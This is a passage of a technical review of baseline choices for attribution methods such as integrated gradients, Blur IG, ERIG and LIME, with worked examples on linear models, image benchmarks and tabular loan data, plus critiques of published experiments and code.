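One proposed method computes a separate replacement image for each network. An optimiser adjusts an image until the features that enter the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, while keeping the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset average. This gave a better compromise between the two measures than the other replacements, partly because of its design. With zero features, the logits consist only of the last layer's constants, and the distance to the training data is the size of the smallest feature vector of any training image. Good results on these two measures therefore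 leave open whether the image represents missing information in any wider sense.

*FRInGe* also defines missing information by the network's response. It changes the photograph step by step toward an image for which the network gives every class the same probability, and collects gradients along the way. This avoids choosing a baseline image in advance.

Picard and colleagues also argue that replacements for deleted pixels should not depend on the photograph, which bears directly on blur and added noise. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution map marks the snow, so deletion removes it first. If a generative model fills the gap to match the rest of the picture, it generates new snow, the network's score hardly falls, and the correct map is rated poorly. They conclude that replacements that depend on the photograph aren't yet trustworthy enough for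 evaluation.

A blur has the same weakness, because blurred snow is still white, and faint noise also leaves the snow in place. But the argument is about testing attribution maps. It is a weaker objection to a blurred baseline in integrated gradients (IG), where the aim may be to find out what the fine detail adds.

It remains unclear where a blurred photograph falls in the trade-off. Sarpong and Commey list a blurred image among the references suited to a particular kind of data, and they count off-manifold perturbations (changes that make an input unlike real data) among the common causes of failure. Whether a blurred image avoids this failure must depend on the blur width $s$. At $s = 0$ it is the original photograph, which has lost nothing and is as close to the training data as possible. At a very large $s$ it is the plain colour that Picard and colleagues call the local mean. A moderate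 blur may do better than other replacements that remove as much information, since real photographs are often partly out of focus, as Fong and Vedaldi argued. But nobody measured the widths in between, and the pattern among the 11 replacements gives some reason to expect that a blur weak enough to keep the image similar to the training data also leaves much of the information the network uses.

### The linear-model result

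The choice of replacement can decide the ranking even for a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Picard and colleagues state two results for deletion:

- If the test sets pixels to zero, the best methods are those that rank pixels by $w_i x_i$. These include IG with a black baseline, gradient times input, occlusion and RISE, which averages the output over random masks.
- If the test adds noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best methods are those that rank pixels by $w_i$, namely the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

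The result for zero is correct, and follows from the earlier argument that a test favours the baseline whose values it uses as replacements.

The result for noise appears to have the order backwards. This noise has a mean of 1/2, so adding it to a pixel changes the expected output by $+w_i/2$. The change counts at every later step as well, which means that the pixel in position $k$ contributes $d - k + 1$ times:

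$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Deletion}] = d\,f(x) + \frac12\sum_{k=1}^{d}(d-k+1)\,w_{u_k}$$

The earliest pixels count most, so the total is lowest when the *smallest* weights come first. Ranking pixels by the gradient, largest weights first, gives the highest possible total, which is the worst score. The same reversal applies to insertion.

The mistake seems to come from the proof for the zero baseline. That proof gives the sum the wrong sign but then uses the order that fits the correct sign, so the two errors cancel. In the proof for the noise baseline, the sum has the correct sign, so the same order is wrong. It would be right for noise with a negative mean.

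With zero-mean Gaussian noise, as in the baseline $x + \epsilon$, the second term vanishes. Every order then has the same expected score, so a good explanation of a linear model scores no better on average than a bad one. The same cancellation gives every feature an average IG score of zero against noisy copies of the input. In a deep network the expected scores can differ, because noise can lower the average output where the output curves.

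A small example shows all of these cases. Take $f(x) = 4x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ at the point (0.1, 0.9, 0.5), where the output is 2.7. The table gives the expected deletion score, with the lowest possible value for each replacement in bold:

| Order of removal | Set to zero | Add uniform noise (mean 1/2) | Add Gaussian noise (mean 0) | Replace with uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight first: $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 2.8 | 16.6 | 8.1 | 11.3 |
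| Largest product first: $x_2, x_3, x_1$ | **1.3** | 14.1 | 8.1 | **7.3** |
| Smallest weight first: $x_3, x_2, x_1$ | 2.6 | **13.6** | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The last column is included because the experiments replace pixels with noise, while the theory adds noise to them. In a linear model, replacing a pixel with uniform noise has the same average effect as painting it mid-grey, so the test favours IG with a mid-grey baseline. Replacing it with standard normal noise, whose mean is 0, has the same average effect as setting it to zero, so both replacements favour the same methods. The theory is therefore of little use for understanding the noise in the experiments, but its broader point holds, because different replacements still favour different orders.

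### Twelve baselines with one attribution method

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients* tests nearly the same list, this time as starting points for an attribution method. It leaves out the local mean and adds an all-ones image and a blurred copy, but doesn't state the blur width. Its "Gaussian" baseline is standard normal noise generated independently of the photograph.

The attribution method is the paper's own, called ERIG. Like IG, it moves from the baseline to the photograph in small steps. At each step it divides the change in the network's output, $\delta f^{(k)}$, among the pixels:

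$$\mathrm{ERIG}_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\,\delta f^{(k)}, \qquad w_i^{(k)} = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$ at that step, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour pixels with large gradients. The weights add up to 1, so completeness still holds.

Unlike IG, ERIG has no factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a black pixel can get a nonzero score with a black baseline, and the inside of a uniform object can get one with a blurred baseline. The blind spot of constant baselines and the edge bias of blurred ones both come from that factor, so this experiment can't measure either. In ERIG, the baseline affects the scores only through the images along the path and the network's response to them.

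The comparison used EVA-02, a vision transformer, and ResNet101, a convolutional network. The localisation test turned each map into a region at each of 19 thresholds and compared the regions with the object's outline. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by region and object divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the thresholds. Higher scores are better for IoU and insertion, lower for deletion.

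| Baseline | IoU, EVA-02 | IoU, ResNet101 | Insertion, EVA-02 | Insertion, ResNet101 | Deletion, EVA-02 | Deletion, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.132 | 0.162 | 0.591 | 0.489 | 0.537 | 0.327 |
| Blurred copy | 0.097 | 0.154 | 0.580 | 0.478 | 0.564 | 0.337 |
| Standard normal noise | 0.032 | 0.158 | 0.612 | 0.457 | 0.558 | 0.330 |
| Uniform noise | 0.091 | 0.166 | 0.618 | 0.455 | 0.549 | 0.329 |
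| Pixels shuffled within windows | 0.027 | 0.137 | 0.549 | 0.425 | 0.659 | 0.376 |

On EVA-02, a blurred baseline gives three times the IoU of standard normal noise, but about a quarter less than an all-zero image. On ResNet101, all three give almost the same IoU. In the insertion test, noise scores better than blur on EVA-02 but worse on ResNet101. In the deletion test, noise scores slightly better than blur on both networks, and zero better than either. The ranking of blur and noise therefore depends on the network and the test, even for this single attribution method.

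The type of noise also matters. On EVA-02, uniform noise has an IoU close to blur's and nearly three times that of standard normal noise. The range of values could partly explain this difference. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, about two thirds of standard normal draws fall outside that range. If the program first rescales the pixels to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the same noise has roughly the contrast of an ordinary photograph.

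The two baselines that keep the photograph's layout, the blurred copy and the copy shuffled within windows, have the worst deletion scores on EVA-02 and are among the three worst on ResNet101. This may be because the network still recognises part of their content, which would leave a smaller change in output to attribute. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't report the outputs for its baselines.

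Another of its measures, an estimate of the random speckle in each map, can mislead on its own. On EVA-02, the estimated variance with standard normal noise is about 5,000 times lower than with a baseline of zeros, even though the noise baseline located objects poorly. The measure also depends on the scale of the scores, so a map can rate as clean partly because all its values are small.

One test in the paper starts with a blurred photograph and restores pixels. The blurred baseline came second of the twelve on EVA-02 and fifth on ResNet101, so it had no clear advantage, although it might be expected to have one, as it did in the ablation tests of 2020. This doesn't show that the problem has gone away for IG, because the advantage in a linear model came from the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which ERIG lacks.

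None of this covers the image plus Gaussian noise as a baseline. For a linear model, ERIG would have the same problem with this baseline as IG. The weights would be the same for every noisy copy and the change in output would average to zero, so every score would also average to zero.

### Blur Integrated Gradients against plain IG

The same paper compares Blur IG, which sharpens a blurred photograph step by step, with plain IG from a black image. This bears more directly on blur, since neither method uses ERIG's weights, but it changes the path and the starting image together. In each cell, IG comes first and Blur IG second:

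| Network | Insertion | Deletion | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | **0.395** / 0.310 | **0.388** / 0.430 | **0.078** / 0.064 |
| EfficientNet | 0.359 / **0.372** | 0.477 / **0.457** | **0.064** / 0.063 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.169 / **0.179** | 0.467 / **0.457** | **0.083** / 0.068 |
| ViT-Base | 0.535 / **0.569** | **0.649** / 0.654 | 0.054 / **0.066** |
| EVA-02 | **0.561** / 0.537 | 0.726 / **0.711** | 0.053 / **0.054** |
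| DeiT3 | **0.644** / 0.528 | **0.679** / 0.694 | 0.021 / **0.047** |

Each method wins three of the six comparisons in every column. The results don't consistently favor blur for transformers. Blur IG has the higher IoU on the three transformers in the lower half of the table, but on a second dataset, of cat and dog photographs, IG had the higher IoU and the better insertion score on all five networks, including two transformers. Blur IG had the better deletion score on three of the five. It also took about six times as long per step, because it blurs the photograph again for every point on the path.

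The difference is clearer on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial images of birds made of labelled parts. One of its tests compares explanations of two classes that each share different parts with the bird in the image. A good method should give a part more weight when explaining the class that has that part. Random changes between the two maps would score about 0.5. IG scored 0.98, 0.92 and 0.91 on the three networks, and Blur IG scored 0.49, 0.58 and 0.53.

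One would expect this if edges dominate the Blur IG maps, because a bird's outline is the same whichever class the map is meant to explain. The artificial birds may exaggerate the effect, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the blurred starting image and the gradual sharpening. Running plain IG from blurred copies of the same bird images would separate them.

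## Blurring a row of a table (Haug and colleagues, 2021)

Haug and colleagues compared baselines for tabular data, including blurred and Gaussian-noise baselines. Blurring a row mixes each feature's value with those in neighbouring columns, but the order of the columns often has no meaning. It may follow the questions on a form, the alphabet or the order in which someone joined two files.

### Column order changes the baseline

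Suppose a lender's model scores loan applicants on age, income, debts and tenure (years in the current job). The columns are standardised, so a value of 2 means two standard deviations above the column's average. One applicant has age 2, income −1, debts 0.5 and tenure 0.5.

To keep the arithmetic short, we can use a kernel of three weights, (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), and repeat the end values beyond the edges of the row. Income stands between age and debts, so its blurred value is

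$$0.25\times 2 + 0.5\times(-1) + 0.25\times 0.5 = 0.125$$

If debts and income swap places, income stands between debts and tenure, and its blurred value falls to −0.25. Nothing about the applicant or the model has changed. The swap affects the other columns too:

| Order of the columns | Age | Income | Debts | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, income, debts, tenure | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
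| Age, debts, income, tenure | 1.625 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Now let the model be linear:

$$f(x) = x_{\text{age}} + x_{\text{income}} - 2\,x_{\text{debts}} + 2\,x_{\text{tenure}}$$

Integrated gradients (IG) gives each feature its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline:

| Order of the columns | Age | Income | Debts | Tenure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, income, debts, tenure | 0.75 | −1.125 | −0.75 | 0 | −1.125 |
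| Age, debts, income, tenure | 0.375 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

In the first order, the applicant's debts count against the loan and tenure is irrelevant, while in the second, tenure counts in favour and debts are irrelevant. The sum of the scores also changes sign, because the model's output for the applicant (1) is below the output for the first baseline (2.125) and above the output for the second (0.625). Both sets of scores satisfy completeness, so a completeness check wouldn't reveal the problem.

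Reversing the order of the columns doesn't change their blurred values, but other reorderings generally do. The same applicant can therefore have up to 12 different baselines if the table has four columns, and about $10^{18}$ if it has 20.

### Units and category codes

If the columns aren't standardised, the blur also mixes units. For an applicant aged 50 with a monthly income of 2,000 euros, with age in the first column and income in the second, the blurred age is 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 2,000 = 537.5. If the table records income in thousands of euros instead, the blurred age is 38.

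Standardising prevents a baseline age of 537, but it doesn't make the average meaningful. The blur lowers the first applicant's age from 2 to 1.25 only because their income is low. An age 1.25 standard deviations above the mean is possible, but the data give no reason to use it as this person's baseline.

Blurring can also turn a category code into a value that matches no category. Suppose a housing column uses 0 for renting, 1 for owning and 2 for living with family, and the columns on either side have the values 2 and −1. Blurring changes a code of 2 to 1.25, which is between owning and living with family.

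Many tables instead use one-hot encoding, with a separate column for each category and a 1 in the column that applies. The blur turns (0, 1, 0) into (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), so the "owner" category keeps half its weight and each of the two neighbouring categories gets a quarter. If the category that applies is the last in its group, the blur moves some of its weight into the next column, such as tenure.

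Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, advise against replacing a categorical feature in an ablation test with a value that isn't one of its categories, such as the mean of its one-hot columns. A baseline with fractions in those columns has the same defect.

### Averaging over random column orders

Table columns have no natural order, so Haug and colleagues blurred a row under 1,000 random permutations of its columns and averaged the results. We can derive the limit of this average if we assume that each value returns to its own column after each blur.

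In a random order, feature $i$ is equally likely to land in any position. Let $a$ be the average weight that the blur gives to a feature's own value. In the example, the two end positions have a self-weight of 0.75, because the repeated end value counts as well, and the two middle positions have 0.5, so $a = 0.625$. The remaining weight, $1-a$, goes to the other features. Each of them is equally likely to land at any given distance from feature $i$, so on average they share this weight equally:

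$$b_i = a\,x_i + (1-a)\,m_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the mean of the other features in the row. The features other than income average 1, so the baseline for income is −0.625 + 0.375 = −0.25. The features other than age average 0, so the baseline for age is 1.25. Debts and tenure keep their value of 0.5.

The formula contains no positions, so it doesn't depend on which values are adjacent. It replaces the original local average of neighbours with a mixture of each value and the mean of the rest of the row. The kernel affects this mixture only through $a$.

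The formula also makes the 1,000 permutations unnecessary if the aim is an averaged baseline, because it gives the exact average immediately. Income's baseline has a standard deviation of 0.31 under a single random order, so the average over 1,000 random orders still has a standard error of about 0.01.

For a linear model, the difference between input and baseline determines the scores:

$$x_i - b_i = (1-a)(x_i - m_i)$$

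The factor $1-a$ is the same for every feature. A wider blur makes all the scores larger in the same proportion, so the ranking of the features doesn't depend on the blur width.

We can also write the difference using the mean of the whole row, $\bar x$, and the number of columns, $d$:

$$x_i - b_i = c\,(x_i - \bar x), \qquad c = \frac{(1-a)\,d}{d-1}$$

If the blur repeats the end values, $c$ is the share of the kernel's weight outside its centre, whatever the number of columns. It is 0.5 for the kernel used here, about 0.6 for a Gaussian with $s = 1$ and about 0.92 for one with $s = 5$.

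The blind spot is now at the row's mean, so any feature with that value scores zero. Debts and tenure have the largest weights in the model, but both score zero because they equal the applicant's row mean of 0.5.

Blur width can still matter for a nonlinear model. The averaged baseline lies on the straight line between the applicant's row and a row with $\bar x$ in every column. IG from the averaged baseline therefore covers only the last part of the path from this constant row to the applicant's row, and $c$ is the length of that part.

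Suppose the output rises with age until age reaches 1 and is flat above that. With $c = 0.5$, the path for age runs from 1.25 to 2, where the output is flat, so age scores zero. With a very wide blur, $c$ is close to 1, so the path starts near 0.5 and age scores about 0.5.

### What the average still assumes

Averaging over column orders removes the dependence on order, but it still adds up values from different columns. This makes sense only if the columns are comparable, and two harmless changes to the table show that they may not be.

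First, we can add a column that the model ignores, such as shoe size, with a value of 3 for this applicant. The row mean rises from 0.5 to 1, which changes the scores of all the other features. Second, we can record debts in the original table as savings, with the opposite sign. The applicant now has savings of −0.5, and the model's weight for the column changes from −2 to +2. The model's output stays the same for every applicant, but the row mean falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

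| Baseline | Age | Income | Debts or savings | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged blur, original table | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged blur, with the unused column | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Averaged blur, debts recorded as savings | 0.875 | −0.625 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| All zeros, in all three tables | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The score for debts can be zero, positive or negative, depending on choices unrelated to how the model treats debts. A baseline of zeros, which represents the average applicant in standardised data, gives the same scores whatever those choices are.

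The averaged blur has a sensible interpretation when all the columns measure similar things on one scale. In a questionnaire where every answer runs from 1 to 5, the row mean is the person's average answer. A score then describes the effect of answering a question higher or lower than that person usually does, provided that a high answer means something similar on every question. Such a table doesn't need a column order, but the explanation then has little to do with blurring.

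### Averaging baselines or averaging attributions

To average over column orders, one can either average the blurred rows and compute the attributions once, using the result as the baseline, or compute attributions using each blurred row as the baseline and average the scores.

For a linear model, averaging the baselines over column orders gives the same result as averaging the scores, because the IG score is linear in the baseline. The results can differ for other models, such as one whose output is the square of income, which is 1 for this applicant. With the averaged baseline of −0.25, income scores 1 − 0.0625, or about 0.94. Averaging the scores over all 24 column orders gives about 0.84, because the baseline varies between orders, which makes the average of its square larger than the square of its average.

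By completeness, the scores from averaged baselines add up to $f(x)$ minus the output for the average blurred row, while those from averaged attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over all the blurred rows, as in expected gradients. Averaging attributions also takes much more computation, since it runs the attribution method once for every order.

### The ablation experiment

Haug and colleagues compared six baselines on five tabular data sets with four attribution methods. One method, KernelSHAP, estimates Shapley values using only the model's outputs. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which features can be added.

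In their ablation test, Haug and colleagues masked the $K$ features with the highest attributions in each row, then measured the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. A larger fall in F1 means the attributions better identified the features the classifier needed.

| Baseline | Result on the ablation test |
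|---|---|
| Expectation (an average over a sample of training rows) | frequently good |
| Blurred row, with random column orders | frequently good, almost identical to the constant |
| Constant | frequently good |
| Row plus Gaussian noise | frequently good |
| Uniform random values | generally worse |
| Maximum distance (the valid row farthest from the input) | generally worse |

No baseline was best throughout. Haug and colleagues conclude that uniform and maximum-distance baselines may not be sensible in practice, and that whether the others are suitable depends strongly on the data distribution. They also caution that KernelSHAP might have done better on more powerful hardware. They suggest randomisation tests as a further check, to see whether an explanation changes after scrambling the model or its training labels.

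F1 compares predictions with the true labels, so the test can penalize a correct explanation when the classifier gets a row wrong. Such an explanation gives the highest ranks to the features that misled the classifier, and masking them can correct the prediction and raise F1. Sturmfels and colleagues avoided this problem in their ablation tests by using only photographs that the network classified correctly.

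### Why blur and a constant did equally well

The formula for the averaged blur suggests why it performed almost identically to a constant baseline. In a linear model, the blurred baseline ranks features by $w_i(x_i - \bar x)$ and a baseline of zeros ranks them by $w_i x_i$. If the row mean is close to zero, the two rankings are nearly the same.

How close it is depends on the number of columns and how strongly they are correlated. The next table gives the typical size (standard deviation) of the row mean for standardised columns, which each have a standard deviation of 1.

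| Number of columns | Uncorrelated columns | Average correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

With 100 uncorrelated columns, the row mean is small next to most feature values, so averaged blur is almost a baseline of zeros. If the columns tend to rise and fall together, the row mean stays large no matter how many columns there are. But positive and negative correlations can cancel, so a table with both may also have small row means.

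One-hot columns usually keep the row mean low as well. In the version of the Adult census data that Hameed and colleagues used, eight categorical columns become 100 one-hot columns, alongside six numerical columns. Each person's row then has 106 values, including eight 1s from the one-hot columns. If the numerical values are standardised and sum to roughly zero, the row mean is about 0.08.

Haug and colleagues have a more general explanation. As Hameed and colleagues summarise it, a baseline may give more discriminative attributions if it better approximates the distribution that generated the data. This fits the good results of the expectation baseline, which consists of real training rows. It accounts less well for the results of the constant, which approximates a distribution with a single point, and it doesn't predict that blur and the constant would agree so closely.

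Both explanations may be partly right, and rescaling the columns would help to tell them apart. If every column runs from 0 to 1, the mean of a row of numerical features will usually be well above 0, so a blurred baseline should rank features differently from a baseline of zeros. If the two baselines still performed almost identically, row means near 0 couldn't be the reason.

The masking step may also have favoured some baselines. If it replaces standardised features with zero-mean random noise, then for a linear model the test favours a baseline of zeros, just as it would if it set the features to zero. It would also favour the expectation baseline, which gives nearly the same scores because the average training row is close to zero, and averaged blur, which does so whenever the row mean is small.

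The maximum-distance and uniform baselines lack this advantage, especially in skewed columns. Suppose standardised income runs from −1 to 9 because a few people earn far more than everyone else. An average income, 0, scores zero against a baseline of zeros. It scores $-4w$ on average against uniform random values, whose mean is 4, and $-9w$ against the farthest valid value, 9. These two baselines therefore make an ordinary income look like one of the most important facts about the person.

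*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* argues that when the baseline is far from the data, the distance from it dominates the scores, which look much the same for rows of either class.

### The result for Gaussian noise

The good result for the Gaussian-noise baseline is harder to explain. In a linear model, a feature's score from one noisy copy is $-w_i\epsilon_i$, so its sign is random. When features are ranked by signed score, one with a large weight is as likely to come last as first. But it comes first more often than the other features because its scores vary more. With weights of 10, 1 and 1, the feature with weight 10 ranks first in about 48% of draws, compared with 33% in a random order. Masking the highest-ranked features can therefore do somewhat better than masking features at random.

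A ranking by absolute scores follows the weights more closely, even if the program first averages the signed scores over several draws. The leftover sampling error is proportional to the weight, so features with larger weights tend to have larger scores. If one feature has twice the weight of another, it ranks higher with a probability of

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan 2 \approx 0.70$$

With five times the weight, the probability is 0.87. Taking more draws doesn't improve this, because it shrinks both scores in the same proportion. The ranking reflects the model's weights, with a lot of random error, and doesn't depend on the row's own values except where the noise reaches a limit.

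A nonlinear classifier adds real differences because its output can curve. The good test result is therefore consistent with the cancellation, but it doesn't show that noisy baselines explain individual rows well. Comparing rankings from repeated runs on the same rows would help, because rankings that come mostly from sampling error would change between runs.

### Objections and a second experiment

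Hameed and colleagues, at the bank Capital One, make three objections to the study. They consider baselines from image processing unsuitable for tables because such baselines produce out-of-distribution rows. They also consider 10 samples too few for baselines that rely on sampling, and criticise the use of a single kind of replacement for all the ablation tests.

The first objection is convincing for a blur in a fixed column order, which can produce an age of 537 or a homeowner value halfway between yes and no. It is weaker for the averaged blur on standardised numerical columns. If the row mean is near zero, this baseline moves every feature partway towards its column average, and the resulting row can be fairly ordinary. Negatively correlated columns are an exception, since giving both the same value may produce a rare combination.

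The objection about sample size can be quantified for the expectation baseline. With 10 training rows, the mean of a standardised column has a standard error of 0.32, so a feature slightly above the true average can easily get a score with the wrong sign. With 50 rows, the standard error falls to 0.14. Hameed and colleagues compared global feature rankings from samples of different sizes with those from the full training data, and found that 50 rows were enough on all their data sets.

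On the third objection, Hameed and colleagues state that the masking used Gaussian blur, whereas Haug and colleagues describe it as random noise. A test that masks with blurred values would favour the blurred baseline, as it did for photographs. Either way, a test that uses only one kind of replacement can't show how much of a baseline's result comes from matching that replacement.

Hameed and colleagues varied the baseline and the replacement values independently to separate the two effects. They trained a two-layer neural network on each of five data sets, one synthetic, and used Deep SHAP, KernelSHAP and IG to explain the predictions. The replacement values were the column's median, a random value from the same column of the training data, and the maximum-distance value.

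They also added four columns of pure noise to each table, since any feature that ranks below these is probably unimportant. They trained a model on shuffled labels to set a floor for performance. If masking pushes the real model below this floor, the masked rows are probably so unlike the training data that the test no longer measures importance. Maximum-distance replacement violated these limits about three times as much as the other two.

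Haug and colleagues score a baseline by the area between its ablation curve and the curve for a random ranking, so a higher score is better. Local rankings differ from row to row, while a global ranking orders features by their average absolute attribution score over all rows.

| Baseline | Local rankings | Global rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Five most similar training rows | 0.037 | 0.087 |
| Median of each column | 0.081 | 0.109 |
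| Sample of the training data | 0.195 | 0.111 |
| Training rows of the opposite class | 0.229 | 0.112 |

The choice of baseline matters much more for explaining individual rows than for ranking features overall. For local rankings, the constant median did less than half as well as the training sample, whereas Haug and colleagues found that constant and expectation baselines both often worked well. One possible reason is that a constant baseline gives a score of zero to any feature whose value equals the baseline, which is a severe problem for one-hot columns. Unless a category covers at least half of the rows, the median of its column is 0, so every row outside the category gets a score of zero for that column.

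The five most similar rows did worst, which suggests that baselines close to the input can do poorly. They differ little from the row being explained, so they leave little to attribute. A faintly blurred or noisy row is also close to the input, but these neighbours are real rows with valid categories, so the result doesn't directly apply to blur or noise. Hameed and colleagues' experiment supports their criticism of the single replacement, but it left out both blur and Gaussian noise, so it doesn't test whether image-derived baselines are unsuitable for tables.

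### A permuted blur in code

Capital One has published code for both of the missing baselines. A function in its *Module ablation.distributions* blurs a table under 1,000 random column orders by default. This isn't Haug and colleagues' code, so mistakes in it don't affect their results, but it shows how easily an implementation can depart from the formula.

The function averages baselines rather than attributions. On each pass, it shuffles the columns, blurs them and adds the result to a running total without restoring the original column order. Each position therefore receives values from all the columns, and its average tends towards the row mean. For the loan applicant, the output would approach 0.5 in every column instead of 1.25, −0.25, 0.5 and 0.5.

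The mistake amounts to blurring the applicant's row with an infinitely wide kernel. For a linear model, this only multiplies the scores by a constant, so the features keep the same ranking. For a nonlinear model, it can also change the ranking, because IG now covers the whole path from the constant row.

A second problem does affect linear models. The function passes the whole table and a single blur width to a filter from SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. Given a single width, the filter blurs by that amount along both the columns and the rows, so each person's values are also averaged with those of the people stored above and below them. Sorting the table by surname instead of customer number would change everyone's baseline. Setting the width to zero along the row axis would prevent this.

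The function may also blur the wrong rows. It takes a table of source data but, unlike the module's maximum-distance function, has no separate input for the rows to be explained. The module lists the blur function alongside the training data as a distribution to sample from. Used this way, the function would supply blurred copies of other people as the baseline for an applicant, and the baseline would no longer be dynamic.

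The code is meant to ensure that all 1,000 column orders are different, but its check never rejects one because it stores the individual column numbers of each order instead of the order as a whole. A working check would make the code loop forever on small tables. Six columns, for example, have only 720 possible orders.

The blur width and noise level have no default values, so users have to choose both. The noise function applies the same noise level to every column and clips the results to the smallest and largest values in the entire table. In a table of ages and incomes in euros, an age with added noise could therefore be as high as the largest income.

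### Whether blur is stochastic

Haug and colleagues call the blurred baseline stochastic, although a blur with a fixed column order is deterministic by their own definition. In the loan example, the first column order gives income a baseline of 0.125 on every run.

The procedure is stochastic because it samples the column orders. Two runs with 1,000 random orders each will almost never give exactly the same average, and for income the two averages would typically differ by about 0.01. Using the formula to average over all column orders makes the baseline deterministic. Fixing the random seed does too, but it only repeats one arbitrary sample.

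The label matters because people usually handle a stochastic baseline by averaging over more runs. Blurring a table in its stored column order gives the same scores on every run, so repeating the calculation doesn't reveal that a different column order would have changed them.

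## Adding Gaussian noise to a row of a table (the LIME sampler)

Gaussian noise doesn't mix columns, so it avoids the main problem with blurring a table. But someone has to choose how much noise to add to each column. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a widely used software package for explaining predictions, has a default setting for this, which makes its tabular explainer a useful example.

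LIME runs the model on its random rows and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The weights of that linear model are the explanation. LIME doesn't use the rows as baselines for integrated gradients (IG), so it shares only the sampling step with a Gaussian-noise baseline.

### How LIME draws its rows

According to the documentation of LIME, the explainer uses the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\mathrm{sd}_i$ of each numerical column in the training data. If the user turns off discretisation, which is on by default, the procedure is as follows:

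1. Draw a standard normal number $u_i$ for each column.
2. Set the column's value to $z_i = \mu_i + \mathrm{sd}_i\,u_i$.
3. Repeat this for 5,000 rows and run the model on all of them.
4. Give each row a weight that falls with its distance from the explained row $x$.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs.

The *sample_around_instance* option changes the second step to $z_i = x_i + \mathrm{sd}_i\,u_i$, which is the Gaussian-noise baseline with a separate noise level for each column, $\sigma_i = \mathrm{sd}_i$. Hugging Face's copy of the code, *lime tabular*, draws the noise independently for each column.

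If these row-centred samples were used as baselines, the IG scores of a linear model would average to zero. LIME doesn't have this problem because its regression estimates the slope from differences in output between samples. The program standardises the columns before the fit, so a feature with weight $w_i$ in a linear model gets a LIME weight of about $w_i\,\mathrm{sd}_i$.

### Sampling around the mean or around the row

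By default, the samples surround the average training row instead of the row LIME is explaining. The weights in step 4 are meant to make the fit local, but they do this poorly when a table has many columns. In the copied code, a sample at distance $r$ from the explained row gets the weight

$$e^{-r^2/(2k^2)}, \qquad k = 0.75\sqrt{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of columns and the program measures distance on the standardised values. Multiplying the normal distribution of the samples by this weight gives another normal distribution. For a feature with standardised value $x_i$, its centre is at $x_i/(1+k^2)$.

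Suppose the model's output is the square of one feature, whose standardised value is 2. The true slope at that point is 4. Ignoring sampling error and the small penalty in LIME's regression, the fit gives these slopes:

| Samples | Columns in the table | Centre of the weighted samples | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the column means | 1 | 1.28 | 2.56 |
| Around the column means | 4 | 0.62 | 1.23 |
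| Around the column means | 20 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Around the explained row | any number | 2 | 4 |

With 20 columns, the explanation mostly describes the model near the average row, where the square is flat. Sampling around the mean can help when a classifier's output hardly changes near the explained row, because samples close to that row give the regression little variation to fit, and more distant ones may cross the decision boundary.

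### What discretisation changes

With the default settings, the explainer first divides each numerical column into quartiles. For each column, it draws a quartile with probabilities taken from the training data, then draws a value within that quartile. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes the second draw as uniform, but the LIME code on uithub uses a normal distribution cut off at the quartile's limits. *Explainability Fact Sheets* also notes that discretising makes the samples more global than local, and that the weighting counterbalances this.

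The counterbalance is weak at the default kernel width. After discretisation, the squared distance is the number of columns in which a sample falls in a different quartile from the explained row. Even a sample that differs in every column gets a weight of $e^{-0.89} \approx 0.41$, compared with 1 for the explained row.

Discretisation also overrides the option to sample around the row. In Hugging Face's copy, the program checks that option only when discretisation is off, so a user who turns on the option and leaves the other settings at their defaults still gets samples from the whole training range.

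The regression's input is then 1 if a sample is in the same quartile as the explained row and 0 otherwise. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes that this loses the obvious link with the gradient, and that the procedure matters most for a value at the edge of a quartile. For a model that returns one standardised, normally distributed feature unchanged, the LIME weight is about 0.4 at a value of 0.6, in the third quartile, and about 1.8 at 0.7, just inside the top quartile. The model's slope is 1 at both points.

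### One noise level for each column

Reordering the columns doesn't change the distribution of the noisy rows in either version of the sampler, because each column keeps its own mean and standard deviation and the draws are independent. With a fixed random seed, individual rows may still change, because a column in a new position gets different random numbers. The effect of these changes shrinks as the number of samples grows.

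The scale of the columns matters, as it did for the rent model. Noise with $\sigma = 5$ in every column would change an applicant's age by about five years but their monthly income by only about five euros, so income would look unimportant just because of its unit.

LIME scales the noise in each column by that column's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 12 years for age and 1,500 euros for income, noise at a fifth of the standard deviation is 2.4 years for age and 300 euros for income. Recording income in thousands of euros divides both the value and its noise by 1,000, so the choice of unit doesn't change the noisy applicant.

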